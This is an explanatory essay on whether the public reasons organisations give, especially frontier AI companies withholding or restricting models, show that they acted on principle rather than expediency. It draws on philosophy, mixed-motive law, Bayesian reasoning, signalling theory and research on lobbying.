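# Can published reasons show that an organisation acted on principle?

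## What does it mean for an organisation to have acted on principle?

Courts write opinions, regulators issue statements of reasons, and companies publish policies and press releases to explain many of their decisions. Most of them keep private the discussion that led to the decision. Outsiders therefore see only the published justification, meaning the reasons the organisation gives in public. They have to work out whether it matches the operative reason, meaning the consideration that made the difference to the decision. Philosophers have written about the gap between the two for centuries, and lawyers have developed tests for it. The gap matters now for frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, because they cite safety for decisions that also affect their revenue.

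A hypothetical AI company finishes a new model and announces that it will not release it. The company says that the model broke into computer networks during testing, and that its safeguards cannot yet stop customers from using the model that way. It does not mention that it also has too few chips to run the model for everyone who would want it, so a launch would have meant slow service or taking chips away from products that already earn money.

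An outsider can ask four things about the statement:

- Is it true?
- Is it a good reason for withholding a model?
- Was it the operative reason?
- Would the company have acted the same way had the reason been costly to follow, say with a data centre full of idle chips and customers waiting?

Independent researchers could test whether the model is dangerous, and anyone can argue about whether that danger justifies withholding it. Neither would show whether the company acted on principle, because a company can cite a true and good reason that had nothing to do with its decision.

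The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts. Its example is a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The obesity figures would be the same under an honest Chancellor, so checking them cannot establish her motive. A motivating reason can also be false. If the AI company's testers mistakenly warned that a harmless model was dangerous, and the company acted because of that warning, its published justification was false but was still its motivating reason.

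So only the questions about why the company acted, and what it would have done against its own interest, concern principle. A principled decision follows a general rule that the organisation would also follow when doing so is against its interest. An organisation makes an expedient decision because it serves the organisation's interest at the time, whatever rule it cites. A case has mixed motives when principle and interest both favour the decision, and either or both may have led to it. A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. These terms don't describe whether the decision was good. Waiting for more chips can be expedient and still be ordinary management, and a company could follow a foolish rule even when that does it great harm.

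### Right conduct without the right motive

The standard example is Immanuel Kant's merchant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), who has a busy trade and charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child buys as cheaply as anyone else. The customers get honest service, but Kant denied that this is enough to show that the merchant acts from principles of honesty, because "his advantage required it". The philosopher Velleman restates the point with two shopkeepers who both give correct change and look the same to anyone watching. One does it because he wants to attract more customers. The other would prefer to shortchange people and refrains solely because it is forbidden.

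Kant's main concern was moral worth, but he also gave a practical reason for a customer to care why a merchant gives the right change. Conduct that conforms to the moral law for some reason other than the law itself is "only contingent and precarious", because that reason will sometimes lead to right actions but more often to wrong ones. The merchant's honesty lasts while busy trade makes it pay. In the same way, a company that withholds a dangerous model only because it lacks chips will release it when the chips arrive. A company that withholds it for fear of lawsuits is closer still to the merchant, since it will behave well for as long as it expects people to trace the harm back to it.

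Outsiders who want to predict a company's conduct need to show only that it would have kept to its rule if its interests had favoured breaking it. Kant set a stricter standard, requiring that duty alone motivate the act, but he thought nobody could establish this from experience, even about themselves. After the most acute self-examination, "some covert impulse of self-love" might still be at work. Executives who sincerely believe that safety motivated them may be wrong, and several executives may have backed the same decision for different reasons.

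### A rule that reaches other cases

Kant's merchant at least follows a consistent rule by charging everyone the same price. Some organisations find a rule only after making a decision, then drop it before the next one. Herbert Wechsler, a law professor at Columbia, objected to judges doing this in *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law* (1959). He also objected to critics who approved of a ruling whenever it helped the side they favoured. He defined a principled decision as one resting on reasons that "in their generality and their neutrality transcend any immediate result". His test was to apply a court's stated reason to the other cases it covers, preferably cases that involve an opposing interest.

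The US Supreme Court of the early twentieth century did badly on this test. Wechsler pointed out that it upheld national authority when that authority was used against labour, as under the Sherman Act, a competition law, but not when Congress tried to use it to help labour. The AI company would face the same test if a model were just as dangerous but the company had strong commercial reasons to launch it.

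Someone can reach opposite results while following the same principle. Justice Benjamin Curtis dissented in the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, arguing that a free Black man could be a citizen and that Congress could forbid slavery in a territory. In 1862 he argued that President Lincoln's proclamation freeing slaves in the rebellious states was unconstitutional. The records of his Harvard class described the second position as "seemingly adverse" to the first. Wechsler mocked as simplistic the idea of judging Curtis only by whether he had helped or hindered the freeing of the slaves. What Congress may do in a territory is a separate legal question from what a president may do to property that state law protects. An AI company that withholds one model and releases a stronger one six months later may likewise be following a single rule, if its safeguards improved in between.

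The idea needs some adjustment before it fits companies. Wechsler argued that legislatures and executives don't have to support their choices with this kind of reasoned explanation. Presumably a private company doesn't either, until it claims to have acted on a rule. His test also examines only the reasons a judge gives, not the judge's motives, so a judge with a sound general argument passes even if he acted out of a private grudge. And a careful drafter can word a rule so narrowly that it covers all the convenient cases and no others. Generality is therefore not enough, so the definition of a principled decision also covers what the organisation would do when following its rule would hurt its interests.

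An organisation can be more or less committed to a principle, depending on how much it would give up to follow it. Hardly any company would keep to a rule if doing so would bankrupt it, but one that would give up a year's revenue to withhold a dangerous model is more committed to its rule than one that would give up a month's.

### When both motives point the same way

The decision to withhold the model is a case of mixed motives, since the danger and the shortage of chips are both reasons to withhold it. Four companies with quite different motives could have made the same decision.

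| What it takes for the company to withhold | Dangerous model, too few chips (the actual case) | Dangerous model, enough chips | Safe model, too few chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, whatever the chips | Withholds | Withholds | Releases |
| Shortage, whatever the danger | Withholds | Releases | Withholds |
| Either one | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds |
| Both together | Withholds | Releases | Releases |

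All four behave identically in the actual case and could publish the same statement about safety. The statement is therefore about as probable from an expedient company as from a principled one. Acts that an insincere company would avoid would distinguish them better.

Safety was the company's real reason if it acted only because of the danger, and a pretext if it acted only because of the shortage.

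The case is less simple when either motive would have been enough for the company to withhold its model. The company would have withheld a safe model because it lacked chips, and it would have withheld this one as too dangerous even if it had enough chips. Neither motive made the difference by itself, so there is no single "real reason", and the company can truthfully cite either. Its decision also counts as principled, because the danger would have been enough without the shortage.

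The company that needed both considerations held back its model because of the combination, and would have released it if either had been absent. Perhaps the managers would have accepted the danger for a profitable launch, but not for a slow and embarrassing one. If they cite only safety, they give a true but partial reason and hide the rest. They mislead a reader who concludes that they will hold back the next dangerous model.

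The same problem arises in employment disputes, where a boss may fire someone both for poor work and out of prejudice. Verstein (2018) reports in *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* that courts increasingly apply a but-for test to such cases, asking whether the employer would have acted differently without the bad motive. According to *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law*, that test is often inadequate when there are two motives. The table supports this. Danger passes the but-for test at the company that needed both motives, even though that company would release a dangerous model as soon as it had the chips. Danger fails the test at the company for which either motive was enough, even though that company would not release a dangerous model when it had the chips.

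"Mixed motive" has a narrower meaning in US employment law. Belton explains in *Mixed-motive Cases in Employment Discrimination Law Revisited* that in a mixed-motive case both a lawful and an unlawful reason moved the employer, while in a pretext case the parties dispute which of the two did. Even then, people can mean different things by "the real reason". Verstein lists four widespread legal rules in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*. They depend on whether the relevant motive was the primary motive, the but-for motive (without which the person would not have acted), the sole motive, or simply one of the motives.

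### A company that admitted to two motives

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has acknowledged mixed motives in print. When it announced GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to build it, or how it had assembled the training data. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave two reasons: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI did not rank them or explain whether either would have been enough. If we substitute competition for the chip shortage, this explanation is consistent with every row of the table.

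Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, was more forthcoming, telling Fortune (2023) that the reason for secrecy was primarily competition and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. A second Fortune article (2023), published two days later, quoted him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". The magazine raised legal liability as another possible motive, which OpenAI had not mentioned.

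Sutskever ranked OpenAI's motives by strength but did not say what it would have done without one of them. His remarks make it likely that competition alone would have kept the details secret. They leave open whether safety alone would have, which is what matters for judging whether OpenAI acted on principle. OpenAI also wrote that it planned to share further technical details with outside parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. That plan fits both motives equally well, since advisers chosen by OpenAI would be unlikely to compete with it or misuse the details.

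### What AI companies publish and what they keep back

The GPT-4 report also influenced how AI companies report on their models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, credits it with presenting test scores, safety disclosures and frank statements of limitations together, a style that companies across the industry adopted in later releases. OpenAI included a system card, a document about one model's risks and what the developer did about them. GPT-4's system card covered risks including disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, and described how experts had tried to provoke harmful behaviour.

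A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI risks it will measure and what it will do when they reach stated levels. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that twelve companies had one in December 2025. Nine had set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. OpenAI, for instance, committed not to deploy a model above its "High" capability threshold until it had sufficiently minimised the associated risks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A risk report is a company's assessment of how much danger its models pose with the safeguards in place.

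Safety frameworks are the closest thing AI companies have to Wechsler's neutral principles, because a company states the rule before it knows which models the rule will restrict. The match is imperfect because all twelve policies provide for revision, so a company can change an inconvenient rule before having to follow it.

An outsider could check whether the decision to withhold the model fitted the rule by reading the rule in the framework, the test results in the system card and the company's view of the remaining danger in the risk report. They could not learn from these documents whether anyone in the meeting had brought up the chips.

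Companies have defensible grounds for keeping such meetings private. A record of the discussion would contain trade secrets, such as what the model costs to run and how much computing power the company has. Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, would cover advice about liability. A candid account of how the safeguards failed would also help anyone who wanted to defeat them. But the same secrecy hides pretexts and leaves outsiders unable to begin Wechsler's kind of criticism. He complained about undisclosed reasoning even in courts, which owe the public their reasons. The Supreme Court extended its ruling against school segregation to public beaches and bath houses in an unexplained order. Wechsler told his audience that neither he nor they could know whether the justices had accepted a general principle against state-enforced segregation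 or only the result in that case.

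## How much does a published reason prove?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief, gives a way to measure how little an outsider learns from a safety statement that principled and expedient companies would both publish:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are an outsider's odds, before seeing a piece of evidence, that the decision was principled. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the decision was principled, divided by its probability if the decision was expedient. Multiplying the two gives the odds the outsider should hold afterwards.

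The company with the dangerous model and too few chips counts as principled if it would have withheld the model because of the danger alone, and as expedient if it would release a dangerous model once it had the chips. An outsider with no view either way starts with a 50% probability that the company is principled. The percentages below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often companies of either kind do these things.

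| Evidence | Principled companies that would do it | Expedient companies that would do it | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety statement | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| A further six-month delay after the chips arrive | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |
| The same delay, with a hidden benefit | 60% | 45% | 1.33 | 57% |

Almost every company would issue the statement, so it raises an outsider's belief that the company is principled by only about one percentage point. Silence would be stronger evidence. Only 5% of principled companies would stay silent, compared with 10% of expedient ones, so silence would lower that belief to 33%. An expedient company therefore has good reason to publish a statement, even though doing so barely improves its standing.

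In the second row, the chips have arrived, but the company still holds the model back for six months while it finishes its safeguards. Some principled companies would settle for a shorter delay, and a few expedient ones would wait for the publicity. Then outsiders learn that the company had just sold year-long contracts for its older model, and that releasing a better one would have led those customers to renegotiate. If that makes the delay attractive to 45% of expedient companies, belief that the company is principled drops from 80% to 57%. (The benefit would probably tempt a few more principled companies too, which the table doesn't include.) An outsider who never heard about the contracts would still be at 80%, so judging a costly act requires some knowledge of the company's business.

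People who agree completely about the evidence can still disagree about the company if they started with different views of it. Someone who gave the company a 20% chance of being principled before the costly delay would give it 50% afterwards, while someone who started at 80% would reach 94%.

### Why cheap talk sometimes informs

The safety statement is cheap talk, meaning that an insincere company could make it as easily as a sincere one. There can still be grounds to believe cheap talk, because listeners act on what they hear, and a speaker who would suffer from their mistakes has a reason to tell the truth. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call it a verbal confusion to conclude that nobody should believe such statements.

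In their example, a firm wants to hire Sally but doesn't know whether her ability is high or low. It has one job that needs high ability and another that would bore an able person. If Sally would be happy only in the job that suits her, she will tell the truth and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and the firm will learn nothing from her claim.

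In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel analysed the intermediate case, where the speaker wants to mislead the listener, but only to a degree. They found that the speaker gives a vague report, disclosing only the range in which the truth lies, and that reports can be more informative when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer.

Suppose an AI company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regulator initially thinks every level is equally likely. The regulator sets restrictions to match the danger it expects. The company wants them 0.1 looser than the danger warrants, but no looser, because an accident would ruin the company too. The regulator can't trust an exact figure from the company, because a company with a model at 0.8 would report 0.7. If the regulator corrected for that by adding 0.1, the company would report 0.6.

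A choice between two words works better. If "dangerous" means above 0.7 and "moderate" means below it, the regulator responds with the average of each range, 0.85 or 0.35. A company at 0.8 wants restrictions of 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it admits that its model is dangerous. A company at 0.6 wants 0.5, so it does better by truthfully saying "moderate". With only two words to choose from, a lie would move the restrictions too far to benefit the company. These figures follow from a standard version of the model that Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. If the company wanted restrictions 0.25 looser than the danger warrants, the regulator would learn nothing even from the two words. People behave roughly this way in the laboratory. In *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, messages became less informative as the players' preferences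 diverged.

The regulator in this example learns about the danger. The company's motive is harder to learn, because nearly every company wants outsiders to think it is principled, just as Sally wants the better-paid job. The sentence "we withheld this model because it is dangerous" may therefore be fair evidence that the model is dangerous but almost worthless as evidence of why the company withheld it.

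Claims about danger are also useful because outsiders can test them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists treat talk about checkable facts separately, as verifiable disclosure, in which the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A company that lets outside researchers repeat its tests comes close to this. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that AI developers' declarations of ethical commitment, by contrast, cannot signal ethical intent on their own. They would do so only if the companies that made them also reliably behaved well.

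Still, a company will sometimes be candid about its motives because being misunderstood would hurt it. If it plans to launch as soon as the chips arrive, it may not want to recruit researchers who admire its caution and would resign publicly on launch day, so it might be franker with job applicants than with reporters. Farrell and Rabin recommend starting from the ordinary meaning of a speaker's words and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" By this test, Ilya Sutskever's remark that OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret mainly because of competition is fairly credible. The remark was easy to make, but a company moved mainly by safety would have had little reason to make it.

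### When an act separates the sincere from the insincere

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how acts can convey information that words cannot. In his example, an employer cannot tell which applicants are worth 1 to the business and which are worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive in this model, but it costs the better applicants less: an amount y costs them y/2 and the others y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

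The weaker applicants won't study if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be more than 1. The stronger ones will study if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. The sorting depends on the difference in cost between the groups. If education cost both groups the same, as Spence points out, all the applicants would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart. By the same logic, a sacrifice that is equally hard for every company shows only that the company was able to make it.

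Sincerity can create the difference among companies. Suppose the act costs a company k, and being believed brings it a benefit B in customers, recruits and friendlier regulators. A sincere company also places a value v on the result itself, which here is keeping a dangerous model off the market.

- An insincere company gains B − k by acting, so it stays out when B is less than k.
- A sincere company gains B + v − k, so it acts when B is at least k − v.

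The act separates the two types when both conditions hold:

k − v ≤ B < k

Suppose the six-month delay costs $100 million and a sincere company would pay $40 million to keep the model off the market for that long. Only sincere companies delay if being believed is worth at least $60 million but less than $100 million. If it is worth $120 million, insincere companies delay as well. If it is worth $50 million, even sincere companies don't delay, so not making a sacrifice doesn't prove that a company was insincere.

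The same calculation can include the hidden contracts. If they save the company $30 million, the net cost of the delay is $70 million, and the separating range falls to between $30 million and $70 million. At a benefit of $80 million, the delay used to separate the types, but now both types delay. Spence noted in a footnote that education may bring other rewards, such as status, which also belong in the calculation. Real companies face different costs and value safety differently, so an act seldom separates the types perfectly. That is why 60% of principled companies and 15% of expedient ones delayed in the opening example, whereas with a perfect signal every principled company and no expedient one would have.

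The condition assumes that both types gain equally from being believed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a case in which they don't. The paper examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one, because it can exploit that trust later, so it will match any upfront sacrifice the restrained state makes.

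The same could happen with an AI company that plans to drop its safeguards once customers depend on it. If g is the extra gain from betraying them, the insincere company now stays out only if B + g is less than k, while the sincere one still acts only if B + v is at least k. No value of k satisfies both conditions unless v is greater than g, so the sincere company must value its model's safety more than the insincere one would gain from the betrayal. Rosenstock adds that a signal expensive enough to be convincing may be too expensive for a company to send and still compete.

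### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal and applies them to governments and AI companies. One example is Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot Claude. The scheme comes from the political scientist Kai Quek, whose *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) classifies a cost by whether the sender bears it now or later and whether it depends on the sender keeping its word.

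| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | What keeping its word does to the cost | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids it | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk | Now | Nothing | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | Nothing | Long-term accounting of how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible | Now | Recovers some or all of it | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

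CSET defines costly signals as those that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well, but a company bears the same sunk and installment costs whether it keeps its promise or breaks it. Those costs are evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company was more willing than an insincere one to take them on in the first place. The objection about hidden benefits also applies to CSET's example of a sunk cost, testing facilities, since a company can use them to build better products. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about these costs differently from governments.

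A sincere company can tie its hands at little expected cost. Suppose the company with the withheld model signs a contract to pay $1 billion if it launches before outside testers approve the safeguards. It expects to pay nothing if it plans to wait, but a very large sum if it plans to launch early, provided that somebody would notice the breach and could enforce the contract. A press release making the same promise risks only the company's reputation, which the company may value at far less than $1 billion.

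Patell and Guest stress that intentions can also change after the signal, because the people in charge change their minds or leave. The money one chief executive spent on safety is weak evidence of her successor's intentions. Installment costs have an advantage because each new payment is evidence about whoever is running the company at the time.

Quek tested how observers respond to the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read about a country that had threatened war over a disputed territory and sent a signal that cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale running up to "extremely costly", then rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. A sunk cost of 10 raised the average rating from 3.42 to 4.27, but a sunk cost of 2 produced a rating of 2.99, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rating at no cost. Small tied-hands and installment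 costs also failed to raise the rating. Only reducible costs raised it at both levels, from 3.11 at no cost to 4.04 at a cost of 2 and 4.95 at a cost of 10.

Quek's participants judged imaginary countries that made threats, which is quite different from judging a company that promises restraint. The experiments also measured what observers believed, not whether they were right. But the pattern makes sense, because observers can infer from a half-hearted sacrifice that the sender could have made a bigger one and chose not to.

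### How people judge convenient motives

People reason in much the same way without doing any algebra. In the early 1970s the social psychologist Harold Kelley described two principles they seem to follow. Under the discounting principle, they give a cause less credit for an act when another plausible cause is present, so a reader who learns about the chip shortage gives the safety motive less credit. Under the augmentation principle, they give a motive more credit when somebody acted on it despite a risk or sacrifice. The safety motive therefore gains credit if the reader learns that the company kept waiting after the chips arrived, at a loss of $100 million.

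An experiment that Edward Jones, Keith Davis and Kenneth Gergen published in 1961 fits both principles. They played students recordings of a man applying to become either an astronaut or a submariner. The students knew that the ideal astronaut was self-sufficient and the ideal submariner sociable, and that the applicant knew this too. When he described himself as the job required, they gave him middling ratings and had little confidence in them. When he described himself as the opposite, which could only hurt his chances, they believed him and were confident in their ratings.

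Discovering a selfish motive can cancel the credit that the company earned by delaying and return the outsider's estimate to 50%. Many people go further and treat the discovery as proof that the stated motive was a pretext, but the odds calculation doesn't support that. A principled company gets the same hidden benefit and also has its rule to follow, so it should be at least as likely to delay as an expedient one. To go below 50%, the outsider needs other evidence, for example that the company lied when a reporter asked about the contracts.

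### Signals with a common cause

We can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent of one another once we know the company's type. If three costly acts meet this condition and each has a ratio of 4, their combined ratio is 64, which would raise an outsider's estimate from 50% to 98%.

Suppose the company delays its model, funds a university safety laboratory and endorses a new law in the spring before it sells shares to the public. Its bankers may have advised all three. An expedient company that followed such advice once would probably follow it again. If 90% of the expedient companies that delayed would also do each of the other two things, compared with 95% of the principled ones, then the second and third acts are no stronger evidence of principle than press releases. The combined likelihood ratio for the three acts is about 4.5, which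 raises the belief that the company is principled to 82%.

Repeated statements add little evidence when they share a source. If ten executives each give an interview about safety, treating the interviews as independent and multiplying their ratios would raise belief from 50% to 63%. If all ten worked from the same briefing note, belief should rise only to 51%, as it would after one interview. CSET observes that matching messages from government and industry can make AI commitments more credible. The effect is much weaker when an official is repeating what a company told her than when the two have separate reasons for what they say.

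Pieces of evidence are less likely to have the same cause if they come from people with different interests. A chip supplier's delivery records and a rival laboratory's test of the model would be worth combining with the company's own account, because the supplier and the rival gain nothing from making the company look principled.

### What if principle and interest always coincide?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that it never applies. Customers avoid dangerous products, regulators punish the companies that sell them, and good researchers like to work for careful employers. If caution is always in a company's interest, principled and expedient companies will do the same things. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, and the outsider's belief doesn't change.

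The sceptic is right that if principle and interest coincided on every occasion, public conduct couldn't distinguish a principled company from a self-interested one. An outsider who only wanted to predict the company's behaviour wouldn't lose much by not knowing which it was, because both would behave well for as long as the coincidence lasted. But it would have to last through every change in the company's circumstances, and a company's interests change from year to year even when its rule stays the same.

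The two motives often lead to different launch dates. Suppose the chips arrive in March and the safeguards are ready in September. A company that was waiting for chips launches in March, and one that was waiting for safeguards launches in September. If the order is reversed, the launch date doesn't reveal the motive, because even a principled company can't run a model without chips and both launch in September. An outsider therefore needs to know which was ready first, not only how long the delay lasted.

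A comparison with another model can provide the same kind of evidence without a wait. Suppose the company has a second model that is just as good at breaking into networks but small enough to run on the chips it already has. Releasing the second model would be strong evidence that the danger was not enough to make the company withhold the first. How the company withholds a model may also indicate why. If it fears break-ins, it has reason to warn the owners of vulnerable networks and guard its own copy against theft. If it is merely short of chips, it has more reason to look for a few customers who will pay extra for early access.

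A company may also have stated its view before it had a stake in the matter. Suppose its founders wrote, years before they had a product or needed chips, that nobody should release a model able to break into networks. The chip shortage can't have prompted that statement. If 40% of principled companies would have made such a statement, against 20% of expedient ones, finding it doubles the odds that the company acted on principle. An outsider who thought this 50% likely would now think it 67% likely.

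Early statements need some care, because the founders gave up little by making them. A company with hundreds of old essays and interviews can find one to suit almost any decision, so the outsider should also look for the ones it has since ignored. The founders may have left or changed their minds. Even a sincere old belief may not have been the reason for this decision. The managers could have agreed with the founders' whole essay and still withheld the model because of the chips.

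## Why demand reasons that may be insincere?

A company that publishes a reason gives outsiders a standard for judging its later decisions, whether or not it believed what it wrote. A safety statement can therefore be worth asking for even if it only moves an outsider's belief from 50% to 51%.

### What a company commits itself to

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made this argument in *Giving Reasons* (1995). A decision concerns one case, such as whether to withhold one AI model. The hypothetical company's reason was that the model can break into networks and lacks adequate safeguards. Other models could share those features, so the reason covers more cases than the decision it supports. "Because it is this model" would cover only this case, but it wouldn't be a reason.

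Anyone who counts those features as a reason in one case has to count them wherever they appear, or explain what is different. The company therefore commits itself to deciding like cases alike when it gives the reason. Schauer regarded this commitment as prima facie, meaning that weightier considerations can override it. A company can also withdraw the commitment openly by changing its published rule, as Anthropic has done with its safety framework.

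Suppose the company finishes a second model that is just as good at breaking into networks, with equally weak safeguards and plenty of chips to run it. The published reason counts against releasing it, even if a rival launches a similar model, because the company said nothing about rivals and would need a further reason to change course. The published reason no longer applies once better safeguards stop the misuse. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is a harder case because the company's literal words don't cover it, but break-ins matter only because of the harm they do, and a biological weapon could do far more.

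If the company had cited the chip shortage instead, it would have made the same decision but taken on a different commitment. It could have launched on the day the chips arrived without contradicting itself.

Publishing a reason commits a company even if the reason is insincere, just as someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it has still promised. When the second model is ready, an expedient company that cited danger must either give up the revenue or visibly contradict itself. If it gives up the revenue, the public gets the same protection that a principled company would have given.

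A company can avoid most of this by being vague. "We are holding this model back out of caution" is compatible with almost anything the company might do next. An outsider who wants a real commitment should ask what the model did in testing and what the safeguards would have to achieve before a launch.

Schauer also saw good grounds for withholding reasons. People who give reasons commit themselves on cases they haven't seen, and may decide some of them badly as a result. Juries don't explain their verdicts, and the US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without saying why. Schauer's later book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* describes parts of legal reasoning as "somewhat resistant to always doing the right thing in the particular case". An AI company that promised never to release a model able to break into networks might have to refuse it to a hospital that wanted to test its own defences.

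### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

A commitment restrains an insincere company only if the company would suffer for breaking it. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *The Market and the Forum* (1986), argued that even purely selfish speakers in a public debate have to appeal to the common good, because they cannot defend a proposal merely by saying that it is good for themselves. Elster later called this effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", and Damele, in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, treats it as key to understanding how people negotiate over constitutions.

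In *Taking Transparency Seriously*, the political scientist Daniel Naurin reconstructs how having to give reasons in public is supposed to change decisions as well as speeches. Some people in politics care about the common good and expect others to as well. Selfish speakers imitate them when an audience is watching. To be believed, they must then give arguments that fit their proposals, and they look opportunistic if they drop an argument once it stops serving them. Some may also come to believe arguments they first made insincerely.

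Suppose an AI company wants the government to bar newcomers from training powerful models. It can't say that this would protect its market share, so it says that powerful models are dangerous. Legislators ask why its own models should be exempt, and the company ends up supporting a licence that every developer, including itself, would need. The licence may still favour a company with a large legal department, but it is closer to the public interest than the ban. If the company later seeks an exemption for its own next model, opponents can quote its testimony.

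Naurin accepts that this chain of steps can work but doubts that it always does. Speakers with an audience may lose interest in persuading one another and turn to public relations. Many also represent a group whose members want to hear that someone is fighting for them, so publicity can make these speakers more openly selfish.

Naurin tested the theory on business lobbyists, who have obvious private interests. Letters to Swedish ministries become public as soon as they arrive, whereas European Commission officials had long kept such letters confidential. A 2001 law on access to documents let him collect about seventy letters that businesses had written to the Commission expecting secrecy. He compared them with letters from similar businesses to the Swedish ministries, choosing environmental issues in both places. In 18 interviews, he also asked lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm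 how a fictitious client, a road transport organisation facing an environmental proposal, should argue.

Naurin's *Public deliberation* reports that industry lobbyists stressed their own group's interests harder in public than in private, whereas Elster's view implies that they should have sounded more public-spirited in Stockholm. Behind closed doors, successful lobbyists still relied on arguments rather than threats or deals. In the subtitle of his dissertation, Naurin says that greater transparency won't make lobbyists "behave any better than they already do". In the abstract of the resulting book, *Deliberation behind closed doors* (2007), he concludes that the positive force of publicity "seems to be overrated" but that business lobbyists adapt to the norms of public debate even in private. The abstract of a companion article, *Backstage behaviour?* (2007), reports that the results support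 negotiation theory, which predicts that openness sharpens conflict between groups.

The finding about private letters makes sense because the officials who receive them have to defend policies to other people, and can't do much with the argument that a policy would make a particular company richer. *Self-interest in new wrapping*, a later study of lobbying, likewise reports that lobbyists often claim their proposals would benefit the whole of society. A public-spirited argument in a confidential letter, including one from an AI company to a regulator, is therefore weak evidence of motive, because a selfish lobbyist would use it too.

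Naurin's comparison measured how lobbyists argued but did not establish whether their arguments later restrained them. That restraint is the part of Elster's theory that matters most here. Naurin also pointed out that lobbyists who meet officials do not make the decision themselves, so executives deciding on a launch might behave differently.

### Does the company have to mean it?

Giving insincere reasons may be wrong even if it restrains the people who give them. Political philosophers have argued about this mainly in connection with laws, which coerce people who disagree about religion and morality. Many hold that citizens and officials owe one another public justifications, meaning reasons that people with different convictions can accept. They disagree about whether the speaker must believe those reasons.

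The legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman defends a duty of sincerity in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011). His earlier essay *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) distinguishes sincerity from candour. A sincere judge believes the reasons in her opinion, while a candid one also discloses other considerations that bear on the case. If the AI company's managers believe that the danger justifies withholding the model but don't mention the chip shortage, they are sincere without being candid.

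They could be sincere in this sense and still have been moved by the chips alone. In the late 1980s, the philosopher Robert Audi proposed a stricter rule for religious citizens who support laws restricting other people's conduct. Under this rule, they should have an adequate secular reason, and that reason should be enough to motivate them even without their religious one. Audi's rule, applied to the company's two motives, amounts to the test for a principled decision.

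*Motive Matters* illustrates why someone might want the stricter rule. In one example, a man opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people, and would oppose it less strongly or not at all if he didn't. He can still borrow arguments from reasonable people who oppose the policy. The paper distinguishes people who disagree "for good reasons" from people who disagree merely "with good reasons".

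Other philosophers apply the requirement to the decision instead of the speaker. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier argued in 2009 that a law is justified when each member of the public has sufficient reason to accept it. Different people can accept it for different reasons, and its supporters don't have to share or state all of them. On this view, withholding the dangerous model could be justified even if the executives privately thought the danger absurd.

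Honesty may also require less than sincerity. Carey's *Public Reason-Honesty, Not Sincerity* defends the distinction. Schwartzman himself develops John Rawls's idea of "reasoning from conjecture", in which a speaker argues from someone else's beliefs without sharing them. Rawls required speakers to be open about doing this. The AI company could meet that requirement by saying, "We think this model is safe, but those of you who believe our critics' tests have good reason to want it withheld." It would then offer a reason it didn't believe without deceiving anyone.

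People waste effort when they believe a false account of a company's reasons. Suppose a company blames unproven safeguards for a decision it made because it was short of chips. If outside researchers spent six months proving that the safeguards worked, the company would find another excuse. But a rule requiring sincerity is hard to enforce, because outsiders can compare a reason with later decisions more easily than with a manager's private beliefs. Reasons that others can accept may be enough to judge the company's decision, though not to predict its next one.

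### Accountability for reasonableness

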